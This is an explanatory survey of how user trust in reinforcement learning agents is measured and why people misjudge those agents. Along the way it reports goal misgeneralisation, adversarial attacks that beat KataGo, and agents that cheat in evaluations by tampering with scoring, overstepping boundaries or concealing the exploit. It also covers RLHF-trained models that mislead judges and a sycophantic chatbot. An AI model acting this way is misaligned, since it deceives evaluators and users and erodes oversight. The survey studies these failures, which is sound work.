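# Calibrating user trust in reinforcement learning agents deployed in the real world

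## What is calibrated trust in a reinforcement learning agent, and how is it measured?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a numerical score for what follows, and changes its behaviour to raise the total score. The method suits tasks that take many decisions in a row, such as driving, walking on two legs or running a cooling plant. The trained system, called an agent, repeatedly observes its situation and acts, following a rule that no person wrote. Anyone who supervises an agent, chooses one or hands work to it has to judge how well it will do. Trust here means that judgement, and it is calibrated when it matches the agent's real competence in each situation.

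Bonnie Muir described the idea of calibrated trust in 1987, writing that a machine's supervisor must learn to trust it as much as it deserves and use it accordingly (recounted in the survey *Tell Me Something That Will Help Me Trust You*, Cancro, Pan and Foulds, 2022). The machines Muir had in mind followed rules that engineers could look up. A trained agent has no such rules, so users need another way to judge how much to trust it.

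### How a reinforcement learning agent works

For example, an agent that drives a car receives a description of its situation, called the state, several times a second. The state includes the car's speed and lane position, the distance and speed of the vehicles around it, and the colour of the next light. The agent then takes an action, such as braking, accelerating or steering. The traffic changes, and the agent receives a new state. During training it also receives a reward, a number that the designers assign to what just happened. The reward is slightly positive for progress, slightly negative for harsh braking, and very negative for a collision.

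The policy is the learned rule that determines the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in each state. In most current agents the policy is a neural network, and a person who reads its weights learns almost nothing about what the car will do at the next junction.

Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, a method for turning trained policies into readable decision trees and formulas, write this goal in the standard way:

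J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ]

Here π is the policy, sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, R is the reward, and E is the average over everything that might happen when the agent follows π. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. If a car makes ten decisions a second and γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps (ten seconds) ahead counts for about 37 per cent as much as an immediate one.

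Q-values also come up throughout the literature on trust in these agents. The Q-value of an action in a state is the total future reward expected from taking that action now and following the policy afterwards. Suppose the light turns amber on an empty road. If braking has a Q-value of 12 and driving on has 11.5, the choice hardly matters. With a pedestrian on the crossing, braking may still be worth 12 while driving on is worth −80. A wide gap between Q-values marks a moment when a mistake would have serious consequences, so such moments are useful to examine when deciding whether to trust the agent.

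Users can easily read too much into a Q-value, though. It is measured in reward points, not as a probability of arriving safely. A value of 12 may mean a guaranteed reward of 12, or a 99% chance of 13 and a 1% chance of −87. Q-values are also estimates learned in training, and they can be badly wrong in states the agent rarely encountered there.

How much of a working system comes from reinforcement learning varies. In robots, it typically supplies motor skills such as walking or grasping, which the robot practises in simulation before trying them on hardware. In vehicles, it may handle decisions such as when to merge, while the part that recognises pedestrians is trained on labelled images. In industrial control, it chooses settings for pumps, valves or chillers, and the effects may appear much later. For treatment advice, researchers usually derive a policy from past patients' records,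 since an agent cannot experiment freely on patients, and a doctor decides whether to follow the policy's advice. A language-model agent learns first from a huge body of text, and reinforcement learning then adjusts it using rewards based on people's ratings or checkable results, such as whether a program passes its tests. Qian and colleagues suggest describing this last case in the same terms as the others, with the user's prompt as the observation and each piece of text the model produces as an action.

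Much of the research on measuring trust used systems other than reinforcement learning agents. Its definitions apply readily to these agents, but its numerical results may not.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

In their 2004 review *Trust in automation*, Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person could lose something. They distinguish it from reliance, which is a behaviour. In their account, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow, which they often do not. An operator may trust an automatic controller but not switch it on because there is no time or because setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Workload and the operator's confidence in their own skill also affect whether trust leads to reliance.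 People may also rely on automation they doubt, as when a tired driver lets the car drive itself.

Lee and See treat trust as an attitude that follows from belief. For measurement, it is more convenient to treat trust as the belief itself, the user's estimate of how well the agent will do, because this estimate, unlike an attitude, can be compared with the agent's success rate.

An agent's trustworthiness is its actual competence at what the user needs, regardless of what anyone thinks of it. Lee and See define calibration as the correspondence between trust and this competence. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the agent's competence. Lee and See call trust that falls short of it distrust, though undertrust is now the more common word.

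Two further properties of trust, resolution and specificity, matter a great deal for trained agents. Resolution is how finely a person's trust separates different levels of competence. It is poor if an agent's performance ranges from excellent to hopeless but the user's trust only moves between "fairly good" and "good". Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular part of the system or a particular moment. A driver with high functional specificity trusts the car's lane-keeping and its handling of roundabouts to different degrees, and one with high temporal specificity trusts the car less once heavy rain sets in. A person's trust can match an agent's average competence and still have poor resolution and specificity.

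A measure of competence also needs a unit, such as a single decision or a whole trip, which the older literature could mostly leave implicit. Cancro and colleagues point out that a supervisor cannot tell from 99 per cent accuracy in testing whether the current case is the one in a hundred that goes wrong, or whether it resembles the test cases at all. Accuracy per decision can also mislead when an agent acts over many steps. If each decision on a trip is right with probability 0.99, the decisions are independent, and one mistake spoils the trip, then a trip of fifty decisions succeeds only about 60 per cent of the time. A user who relies on the 99 per cent figure when handing over the whole trip will therefore overestimate the agent's chance of success.

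Researchers describe the behaviour that follows from bad calibration using terms from Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and Automation* (1997). Misuse is overreliance, where people stop monitoring properly or let the machine's output bias their decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse, which they say is commonly caused by false alarms. Their third term, abuse, is when managers and designers automate a job without regard to how this affects the people who still work in it. Lee and See give examples of misuse and disuse from conventional automation. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

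### What a wrong belief costs

Whether an error in trust does harm depends on what is at stake. A small experiment in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this. People cleared a table together with a robot arm. The robot moved towards an object, and the person either let it continue or stepped in and picked the object up. Everyone knew the payoffs beforehand. In the main experiments, the robot's behaviour came from a planning algorithm rather than reinforcement learning, and in one condition the algorithm took the user's trust into account. The same reasoning about payoffs applies to a trained agent.

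| Object | Robot succeeds | Robot fails | Person steps in | Letting the robot act pays if its chance of success is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water bottle | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fish can | 2 | −4 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Wine glass | 3 | −9 | 0 | 0.75 |

The last column is calculated from the others. If the robot succeeds with the glass with probability p, letting it act has an average value of 3p − 9(1 − p) = 12p − 9. Stepping in has a value of 0, so letting the robot act is better only when p exceeds 0.75. For the can, the average value is 6p − 4, so the threshold is two thirds. With the sealed bottles, letting the robot act loses nothing even if it fails.

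Suppose the robot's true chance of success with the glass is 0.9, but a user believes it is 0.6. The user expects an attempt to be worth −1.8, so they step in and get 0, forgoing an average of 1.8 each time. Another user believes the chance is 0.9 when it is actually 0.1, the figure Chen and colleagues used to work out how a clumsy robot should behave. This user lets the robot try, expecting to gain 1.8, and loses 7.8 on average.

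Overtrust can lose more points than undertrust. When a user's belief is on the wrong side of the threshold, the average loss per glass is twelve points times the distance between the robot's true probability of success and 0.75. Undertrust can therefore lose at most 3 points per glass, which is what a perfect robot would have earned, while overtrust can lose up to 9. Once a belief leads to the wrong decision, how far off it was doesn't change the loss.

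A user's belief about an agent can be well off and still lead to the right decision, as when someone who estimates a robot's reliability at 0.8 when it is 0.99 lets it take the glass. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019), a study of automated driving, describes calibrated trust as an exact match with the system's capability, shown by the absence of both misuse and disuse. An exact match does lead to the right decision if the user acts on it, but correct use does not show that the match is exact. A person may use an agent correctly for months with a belief that is quite wrong, until the stakes change and the threshold moves past that belief.

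The success rate a robot needs before a user should rely on it depends on the task. A robot that succeeds seven times in ten with either object should be trusted to pick up the can, for an average gain of 0.2, but not the glass, where it would lose 0.6 on average. The right level of trust therefore depends on what the robot is about to pick up, and advice such as "trust this system more" is useful only if it specifies the task.

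With the same payoffs, poor resolution reduces what a user earns. Suppose the robot's chance of success with a glass is 0.99 on a clear table, 0.9 on a crowded one and 0.6 when the glass is wet, and each case comes up equally often. A user who believes the chance is 0.83 in every case is right about the average and would count as well calibrated in many evaluations. But this user lets the robot take every glass and earns 2.88 over the three cases. A user who knows the robot is less reliable with wet glasses steps in for those and earns 4.68.

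### Questionnaires and choices

The easiest way to measure trust is to ask people how much they trust the agent. Chen and colleagues used four questions from Muir's research. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how far they could predict the robot's behaviour from one moment to the next, how far they could count on it to do its job, how much faith they had that it would cope with similar situations in future, and how much they trusted it overall. The trust score is the average of the four ratings. Participants answered the questions before they started and again after every object.

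To convert trust scores on this scale into believed probabilities of success, Chen and colleagues fitted a curve for each object to the answers and decisions of 222 people. The same score could therefore mean one belief about the can and another about the glass. They assumed that people choose with some randomness but more often take the option that looks better. Under this assumption, a person who believes the robot has a 0.6 chance of succeeding with the glass lets it proceed about 14 per cent of the time, compared with about 86 per cent for a person who believes the chance is 0.9. The model that included trust predicted behaviour slightly better than one without it (log-likelihoods of −153.37 and −156.40), but it also had more parameters to adjust. People varied a lot, so a questionnaire score is a weak guide to what any one person will do.

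The score is also a single number for the whole robot, which Chen and colleagues list as a limitation of their approach. It cannot show that somebody trusts the arm with cans but not with glass. Asking "out of ten glasses, how many will it move safely?" avoids both problems, because the answer is about one task and is a count that can be checked against the robot's performance.

People's choices are harder to fake than their answers on a questionnaire, especially when money is at stake. One experimental design shows people two agents and pays them according to how well the one they pick then performs. This tests whether they can tell which agent is better, which is what a buyer needs, but it measures only how they rank the agents. If one robot handles glasses successfully 60 per cent of the time and another 50 per cent, a person can pick the better one, earn the bonus, and still be wrong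 to trust either with glasses.

Delegation comes closer to everyday use. Before a task begins, the person decides whether to do it themselves or leave it to the agent. That decision depends on both their trust in the agent and their confidence in themselves. In the table-clearing game, stepping in always yields 0. If the person instead broke one glass in ten, stepping in would be worth −0.9, and the robot would be the better choice with only about a 0.68 chance of success. Two people with the same accurate view of the robot can therefore rightly make different choices if their own skills differ, and an experimenter who has not measured those skills will wrongly judge one of them to be miscalibrated.

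Trust can be measured through take-over decisions, in which a person watches the agent and may stop it at any moment. This is the natural measure for a driver or a plant operator, and Chen and colleagues used it. The person can make two kinds of error, which Cancro and colleagues call a missed intervention, when the person should have stopped the agent but didn't, and a bad intervention, when the person stopped the agent although it would have done better. Bad interventions are hard to count outside the laboratory because once the driver has braked, nobody can see what the car would have done. In a simulator, the experimenter can go back to the same state and let the agent continue.

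Take-overs also reveal trust only when failure has consequences. Participants mostly let the robot take the bottles even when their trust was low, which was the right choice because dropping a bottle carried no penalty. An observer who counted only bottles would have concluded that everyone trusted the robot. Tasks with different stakes reveal more. A person who lets the robot take the can but stops it at the glass probably puts its chance of success somewhere between two thirds and three quarters, if they think it equally good with both. As Lee and See note, real reliance has more degrees than letting the robot act or taking over. For example, a driver can leave the car in control while keeping both hands on the wheel.

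### Calibration as a distance

All of these measures describe only the user's side. Calibration also depends on the agent's side, and several researchers have tried to reduce the comparison between the two to one number.

Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, define the trust calibration distance as the total reward a person and an AI adviser could have earned with the best possible decision every time, minus what they actually earned. Zero means perfect calibration. They then train a contextual bandit to advise, case by case, whose opinion to follow. A contextual bandit is a simple relative of reinforcement learning that learns from rewards which option suits which circumstances, but its choices do not affect the circumstances it faces next.

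The measure was applied to data from three earlier experiments, in which people predicted the outcome of speed dates, estimated the risk that released defendants would break their terms, and diagnosed growths in the colon. In every case the AI was an adviser giving one opinion at a time, not an agent acting over many steps. The medical data covered 8,619 diagnoses, with a point added for each correct one and a point deducted for each mistake. The doctors, who had seen the AI's advice, scored 5,979, which was 2,640 short of a perfect score. The AI's own diagnoses scored 6,303, so the doctors would have done better to follow it every time, which points to undertrust in at least some cases. The best of the bandits scored about 7,858, reducing the shortfall to 761.

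The distance is a flawed measure of trust, though, as the wine glass example shows. Suppose the robot succeeds nine times in ten and the user knows this. The user lets it act and earns 1.8 per glass on average. With perfect hindsight, the user would let it act on the nine good attempts, step in on the bad one, and earn an average of 2.7. The distance is therefore 0.9 per glass, even though the user's belief is exactly right. Henrique and Santos set the best possible reward at a perfect score in all three data sets, so the distance counts bad luck and hard cases as failures of trust.

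The problem is worse with the defendants. People estimated risk from 0 to 100 per cent and lost a point for every percentage point between their answer and the outcome, which counted as 0 or 100. Someone who correctly puts a group of defendants at 30 per cent loses 42 points per case on average, while someone who answers 0 for all of them loses 30. The bandit that scored best on these data got the same total in each of 100 reshuffled runs, and that total was a multiple of 100. Always answering 0 would produce this pattern, and a bandit that gives everyone the same answer has not learned whom to trust.

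Agents that act over many steps present two more obstacles. Henrique and Santos assume that the result of each decision is visible immediately and without error, which they acknowledge is often untrue in practice. Their set-up also treats each case as separate, but a driver who takes the wheel changes every state that follows, making it unclear which decision led to which reward.

### Why a higher rating proves little

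Researchers often show people an explanation or a new display, ask how much they trust the system, and treat a high or rising score as success without comparing it with how reliable the agent is.

In a recent study, Qian and colleagues used three standard algorithms to train real reinforcement learning agents on two Atari games and a moon-landing simulation, then fitted simple models to imitate the agents. Their user study used one decision tree for one game, *Ms. Pac-Man*. Fifty people worked out from the tree which action it would give in four situations, then rated their trust in it from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). They call this a "Trust Calibration Task", but it doesn't compare the ratings with how well the tree or the agent plays, so it can't show whether people trusted the tree too much or too little.

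The rating also applied to the tree rather than to the agent it imitates. In *Ms. Pac-Man* this may matter little, because the tree earned almost the same reward as the agent. But in the moon-landing task, one tree chose the same action as its agent in 78 per cent of states and earned less than half the agent's reward, so trust in that tree would be a poor guide to how much to trust the agent.

Another of their results shows how poorly a trust score can reflect competence. One algorithm produced a *Ms. Pac-Man* agent that took the same action at every step, so the tree that imitates it is a single box that always chooses action 8. Anyone could predict what this agent will do, so it deserves a 7 on Muir's question about predictability, but that score doesn't measure whether it can play.

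High trust does not prove that trust is poorly calibrated. Lee and See report a 1993 study in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4 per cent of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, compared with 18.7 per cent for people who scored low. Lee and See tentatively suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the particular machine. But more trust was not always better in Chen and colleagues' simulations of a table-clearing game, where a robot designed to maximise trust earned less for the team than one designed to maximise reward.

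### When the label comes from the settings

One way to measure calibration is to estimate the user's trust and the system's trustworthiness and compare them as the work goes on. *CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) describes a test system that does this and reports what went wrong with it. Fifteen people worked on hiring, financial or legal tasks with a chatbot that ran on a commercial language model. Such models are usually trained partly with reinforcement learning, but here the model only answered questions. Over 144 steps, the system kept a human score and a machine score, each between 0 and 1. The human score came mostly from whether the person accepted each answer, and partly from ratings. The machine score changed when a researcher behind the scenes marked an answer as better or worse. The system recorded overtrust when the human score exceeded the machine score by more than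 a threshold, and undertrust when it fell short by more than the threshold.

All fifteen sessions started in undertrust, even though participants' average intention to trust the chatbot was about 5 on a seven-point scale. Undertrust was judged by comparing a machine score with a human score, which both lie between 0 and 1 but don't measure on the same scale. The machine score started at 0.925, the underlying model's mark on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam for language models. The human scores came from a questionnaire and started between 0.54 and 0.746. If the designers had started the machine score at 0.66, the average participant would have started as well calibrated with the same questionnaire answers.

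The threshold mattered as much as the starting value. At the settings in use, between 0.06 and 0.08, the system would have flagged 103 of the 144 steps as miscalibrated. With the same scores, a threshold of 0.15 would have flagged about half the steps, and a threshold of 0.30 only 9 per cent. Ding and colleagues gave the legal tasks the strictest threshold because the stakes were highest. Those tasks still produced the fewest flags, since the gaps between their scores happened to be smaller. The designers settled on these thresholds in pilot runs, whereas the threshold in the wine-glass example follows from the payoffs.

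Some labels also resulted from timing. The machine score fell as soon as the researcher planted a flaw, but the human score could respond only at the next step, after the participant had seen the flawed answer. In one legal session, the machine score dropped to 0.492 and the system recorded an overtrust gap of 0.384, the largest of the session. One step later, after the participant had seen the answer, the gap shrank to 0.158. In 16 of 25 such cases, the human score did not change, so any change of label came from the researcher's entry.

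Ding and colleagues conclude that the machine score should start from evidence about the kind of task at hand, or that the system should give no verdict until it has some. For an agent trained in a simulator, engineers can often get that evidence by running the agent many times from the same state and counting how often it succeeds. This takes a large number of runs. If the agent succeeds in 80 of 100, its true success rate could easily be anywhere from 72 to 88 per cent, so it may or may not reach the 75 per cent required for the wine glass. A thousand runs narrow the range to about 2.5 percentage points either way. The success rate in the simulator may still differ from the real one, for example if a wet glass is more slippery in reality than in the simulation.

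## Why do people misjudge what these agents can do?

A success rate measured over a thousand runs can be accurate and still mislead, because it is an average. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, 2026) studied what averages leave out in agents built on commercial language models, which developers usually train partly by reinforcement learning. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general-assistant tasks, such as searching the web and working with files, and on 26 airline customer-service tasks. Each agent attempted every task five times.

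One consistency score computes (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the share of attempts that succeed, and averages the results over all tasks. A task on which the agent always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one on which it succeeds half the time scores 0. Suppose two agents both succeed in 80 per cent of attempts. Agent A always completes four tasks in five and never completes the fifth, so it scores 1. Agent B has a 0.8 chance of success on every task, so it scores 0.36. A user who expects an 80 per cent chance of success on every task is right about B, but slightly underestimates A on most tasks and greatly overestimates it on the rest. With experience, A's user can learn which tasks not to give it, but B's user can't, because B is equally likely to fail on any task.

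Rabanser and colleagues found only modest consistency in all 15 models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Many agents were also sensitive to rewording that left an instruction's meaning unchanged. Watching an agent complete a task is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the agent will complete it again, which favours overtrust. The study tested agents on two benchmarks and did not examine users directly. Anyone who relied on the original airline scores, however, would have trusted the agents too little, because 24 of the 50 tasks had faults such as wrong answer keys, and the agents' accuracy rose significantly once the researchers left those tasks out.

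### Skilful pursuit of the wrong goal

Some failures occur only in situations that an agent's average performance doesn't cover. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Langosco, Koch and colleagues, describes a 2021 experiment in which an agent learned through reinforcement learning to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it, the agent still handled the obstacles well but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

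In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but acts as if it had a different goal, one that matched the reward only in training. In one experiment, "reach the coin" and "go right" earned exactly the same reward during training, so nothing in the training favoured the goal the designers wanted. In another, the agent earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting every key made sense. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

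Goal misgeneralisation makes users more likely to overtrust an agent, and watching more training levels doesn't correct this. The agent reaches the coin in nearly all of them, whether it has learned to seek the coin or just to go to the end of the level, where the coin is always placed during training. The agent's skill also hides the problem, because people would notice if it got stuck against a wall, but an agent that moves fluently to the wrong place looks competent until somebody checks where it was supposed to go. Its internal estimates of future reward may not help either, because Langosco and colleagues found that the part of the agent that makes them had learned a different stand-in goal from the part that chooses actions.

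The evidence that trained agents can fail like this is strong, since the result held across several games and repeated training runs. How often deployed agents fail this way is much less clear, because the researchers built the training levels to make the failure possible. They also found that placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the problem.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes training agents to minimise their largest regret, where regret is the gap between the best reward possible in a level and the reward the agent earns there. Ordinary training maximises average reward, so a rare kind of level hardly affects the result. When training minimises the largest regret instead, poor performance on a rare level still counts, and the paper proves that a policy which achieves this aim does not misgeneralise in the way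 described. In grid-world tests, existing regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary training, though they didn't always find such a policy. It helps users to know which features of the situation always occurred together in training, and whether they still do.

### Superhuman players and beginners' mistakes

The best-known example of an excellent record hiding a simple weakness comes from Go. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022, learned by reinforcement learning from games against itself. That year, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second agent solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. They could query KataGo's moves but could not read its weights. Their agent won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, and 72 per cent when KataGo searched ten million positions per move.

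A program trained to attack KataGo, a superhuman Go program, beats it by luring it into forming a large ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring, a danger KataGo doesn't detect in time. Human experts learned this method and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. Yet the attacker plays Go badly and loses to amateurs, while KataGo beats professionals, so no single ranking of playing strength can account for all these results. A person who ranks KataGo above all these players will wrongly conclude that it is safe against every one of them.

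A follow-up, *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* by Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), tested three ways to repair the weakness:

- KataGo's developer had added ring positions to its training since December 2022. A new attacker beat the December 2023 version in 91 per cent of games with a different trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. Another beat the May 2024 version in 56 per cent of games with a larger ring, even with a great deal of search.
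- The researchers alternated attack and defence for nine rounds. A fresh attacker, trained with under 5 per cent of the defender's computing effort, still won 81 per cent of games at a moderate search setting.
- They replaced the type of neural network. The new program, which played at professional level, also lost to ring attacks.

With the network type ruled out, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause, because an agent that plays only against copies of itself may never encounter the positions that defeat it.

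These results are direct and repeated, but they justify less trust only where someone can steer the agent into situations it handles badly. They don't change KataGo's record against ordinary opponents. A fraudster can choose what to write to a customer-service agent in order to defeat it, but nobody chooses the weather to defeat a cooling plant's controller. A user who expects a success rate measured without adversaries to hold when they are present will overtrust the agent.

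### Agents that look alike

People often judge an agent by its maker, its type or its predecessor, and may assume that an update has improved it. Recent tests of cheating suggest that such guesses can be far off. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of the security company's tests, reports how often 20 language models cheated as agents on 25 task scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs. Two Google models from the same family, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 8.0 and 18.6 per cent. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, at 62.8 per cent (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

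Cheating here includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and overstepping a boundary. In Faisal's example, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. If these rates held in an office that gives an agent twenty tasks a week, the model with the lowest rate would cheat about once in six weeks, and the model with the highest rate would cheat twelve or thirteen times a week. A user who expects both to behave the same way will overtrust one or undertrust the other.

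The rates depend on the test, though. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also reports finding cheating in every one of its capability evaluations. The spread was narrower in its cybersecurity tests, where the rates were 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4, 11.4 for GPT-5.5 and 9.1 for Claude 4.7 Opus, over 475 runs each, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

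Cheating also corrupts the evidence users base their trust on. AISI points out that a model may appear to have completed a difficult task when it has only exploited the test. When the testers asked, most of the models' answers did not disclose this. Undetected cheating of this kind always biases users toward trusting too much, because a failure is recorded as a success.

### From one performance to general competence

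Users also wrongly assume that an agent that does one task well will do others well, as a person would. The roboticist Rodney Brooks described this error in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (2015) and returned to it in *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI* (2017). The inference usually works for people because certain human abilities occur together. For example, anyone who can beat a Go champion also knows how to rescue a surrounded group of stones. An agent may have one of these abilities without the other, because training improves whatever earned reward and may or may not improve anything else.

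This inference usually leads people to overtrust an agent after an impressive demonstration. It can also lead to undertrust, as when someone sees KataGo fall for the ring trick and concludes that it is a weak player. Brooks argues that people reason this way but doesn't measure how often they do or how far it misleads them. The Go and CoinRun results show that such conclusions would be false for real trained agents, but the evidence here that people draw them is mostly everyday experience.

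### Letting the machine do the looking

Automation bias is the tendency to use a machine's output in place of one's own search for information. It leads people to miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm, or to follow the machine's advice even though other evidence in front of them contradicts it. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students perform simulated flight tasks with or without an aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, the students who had it missed the event far more often than those without it, even though both groups had the same accurate instruments.

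Automation bias makes people rely on a system more before it makes them trust it more. A driver may know that the car is imperfect and still stop checking the mirrors. Drivers who don't check notice only the obvious failures, so the car seems more reliable than it is and they come to overtrust it. There is good evidence of this bias in people using alarms and advice systems with fixed rules. It is reasonable to expect it with reinforcement learning agents too, since the habit is the user's, but the size of the effect may differ. An agent that acts several times a second leaves the user less time to check each action than an aid that gives occasional advice.

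### First impressions and first failures

Users who give an agent's early results extra weight are making an error, whether or not the agent has changed since. If its competence is constant, the order of its successes and failures shouldn't matter. For a user who starts with no opinion, a simple estimate of its success rate is (successes + 1) ÷ (attempts + 2), so eight successes in ten attempts give 0.75 whether the two failures come first or last. If the agent has changed, recent results should count for more. Such changes are common with agents whose developers update them every few months.

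Early good luck leads people to trust an agent too much and early bad luck leads them to trust it too little, though the experimental evidence for this is mixed and depends on when researchers ask about trust. In *Impact of Robot Failures and Feedback on Real-Time Trust* (2013), Desai and colleagues had people supervise a robot whose reliability dropped at different points in a drive, and asked about their trust throughout. Early drops reduced trust in a way that a single questionnaire at the end did not detect. Trust also lagged behind changes in the robot's reliability. The robot followed programmed rules, so the study shows how people respond to changing reliability but not how they judge a learned policy.

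There is firmer evidence that people trust automation too little after seeing it make mistakes. In *The role of trust in automation reliance* (2003), Dzindolet and colleagues gave people an automated aid for spotting soldiers in photographs. People expected the aid to do well, but distrusted even a reliable one after seeing it err. Telling them why it might err restored their trust, even when that trust was unwarranted. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people who had seen a forecasting formula err were less willing to use it, even when they had also seen it outperform a human forecaster. Neither study used reinforcement learning.

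A single error is sometimes a good reason to stop relying on an agent, depending on how many times it has already succeeded. The robot that handles wine glasses, for example, is worth using only if it succeeds more than 75 per cent of the time. After three successes, the simple estimate of its success rate is 0.80, and one failure lowers it to 0.67, so the user should step in. After twenty successes, one failure lowers the estimate only from 0.95 to 0.91, so a user who takes over at that point is overreacting.

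Disuse also tends to last, because someone who stops running an agent gets no further evidence about what it can do. A user who happens to see it perform badly in the first week can underestimate it for years. Users who trust an agent too much keep running it, so they will probably see it fail and correct their belief.

### Sound moves that look like errors

People sometimes mistake an agent's good decision for an error. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo, trained partly by reinforcement learning, made a move in a match against the champion Lee Sedol that some commentators first took for a mistake. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of surprising results from reward-driven systems, describes this "Move 37" as defying centuries of conventional wisdom and opening up new strategies for human players. A supervisor with the power to overrule AlphaGo might well have blocked the move.

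Reinforcement learning makes strange but good actions likely because it rewards results, whether or not anybody has played that way before. *AI Finds A Way* stresses that the same process also produces exploits that satisfy the reward but defeat its purpose. KataGo's move giving away two stones also looks odd, but it is a blunder. So users can learn little from the strangeness of an action alone. Those who assume strange actions are mistakes will take over too often, while those who have heard about Move 37 may excuse real blunders as genius.

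This cause has the weakest evidence of those discussed here. AlphaGo's Move 37 shows that sound play can look wrong to experts, but one example can't show how often supervisors of trained agents overrule good decisions.

### When the reward is a person's approval

People also misjudge language models because these models, unlike a Go program, are trained partly to give answers that people rate highly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the first model to score well with the second. The reward therefore measures how correct an answer looks to people, even though the designers want answers that are correct.

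Training a model to maximise human approval can lead users to trust it too much. Suppose a model is right half the time, and judges accept 80 per cent of its correct answers and 40 per cent of its wrong ones. Its approval rate is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 60 per cent. Training could raise this to 72.5 per cent by making the model right 81 per cent of the time, or by making its wrong answers so convincing that judges accept 65 per cent of them. Both changes earn the same reward, but the second doesn't improve accuracy. Users would then trust the model more, even though only 55 per cent of the answers they accept would be correct, down from 67 per cent.

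*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens under ordinary training. The researchers used two models of about seven billion parameters each, small for the time. One chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs. For the questions, the researchers tried two rewards, one learned from judgements of similar arguments and a more general one learned from users' preferences between chatbots. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, because people who check programs mostly try a few simple cases.

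Thirty-five experienced readers judged answers to questions, with three minutes for each. Ten students with programming experience judged programs, which they could run, with ten minutes for each. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF. After RLHF, the model's answers were barely more accurate in any of the three settings, but the judges approved more of them in all three.

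| Task and reward | Rise in approval, percentage points | Judges' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers accepted, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

With the task-specific reward, judges did worse than chance at choosing between the two answers. The readers used their full three minutes for both versions, and the students spent slightly longer on programs from after RLHF, so lack of effort doesn't explain the poor judgments. The trained model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more convincing. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual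 correctness instead, the model misled people far less often, which suggests the reward was the cause.

Later work has cast serious doubt on these numbers. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected the bugs in one of the three settings, they found no evidence for the original claims there. The rise from 41 to 65 per cent is therefore not a reliable measure of the effect of standard RLHF. They still accept the general claim that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and they write that this has happened in products.

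The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) recounts a well-known example from April 2025, when an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the chatbot extremely sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. When a user claimed to feel like a god and a prophet, it responded with admiration. Such flattery can lead people to overtrust a model even though its arguments are no better, because people rarely check an answer that agrees with them. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses how the preferences people express skew the reward, which in turn shifts the model's behaviour.

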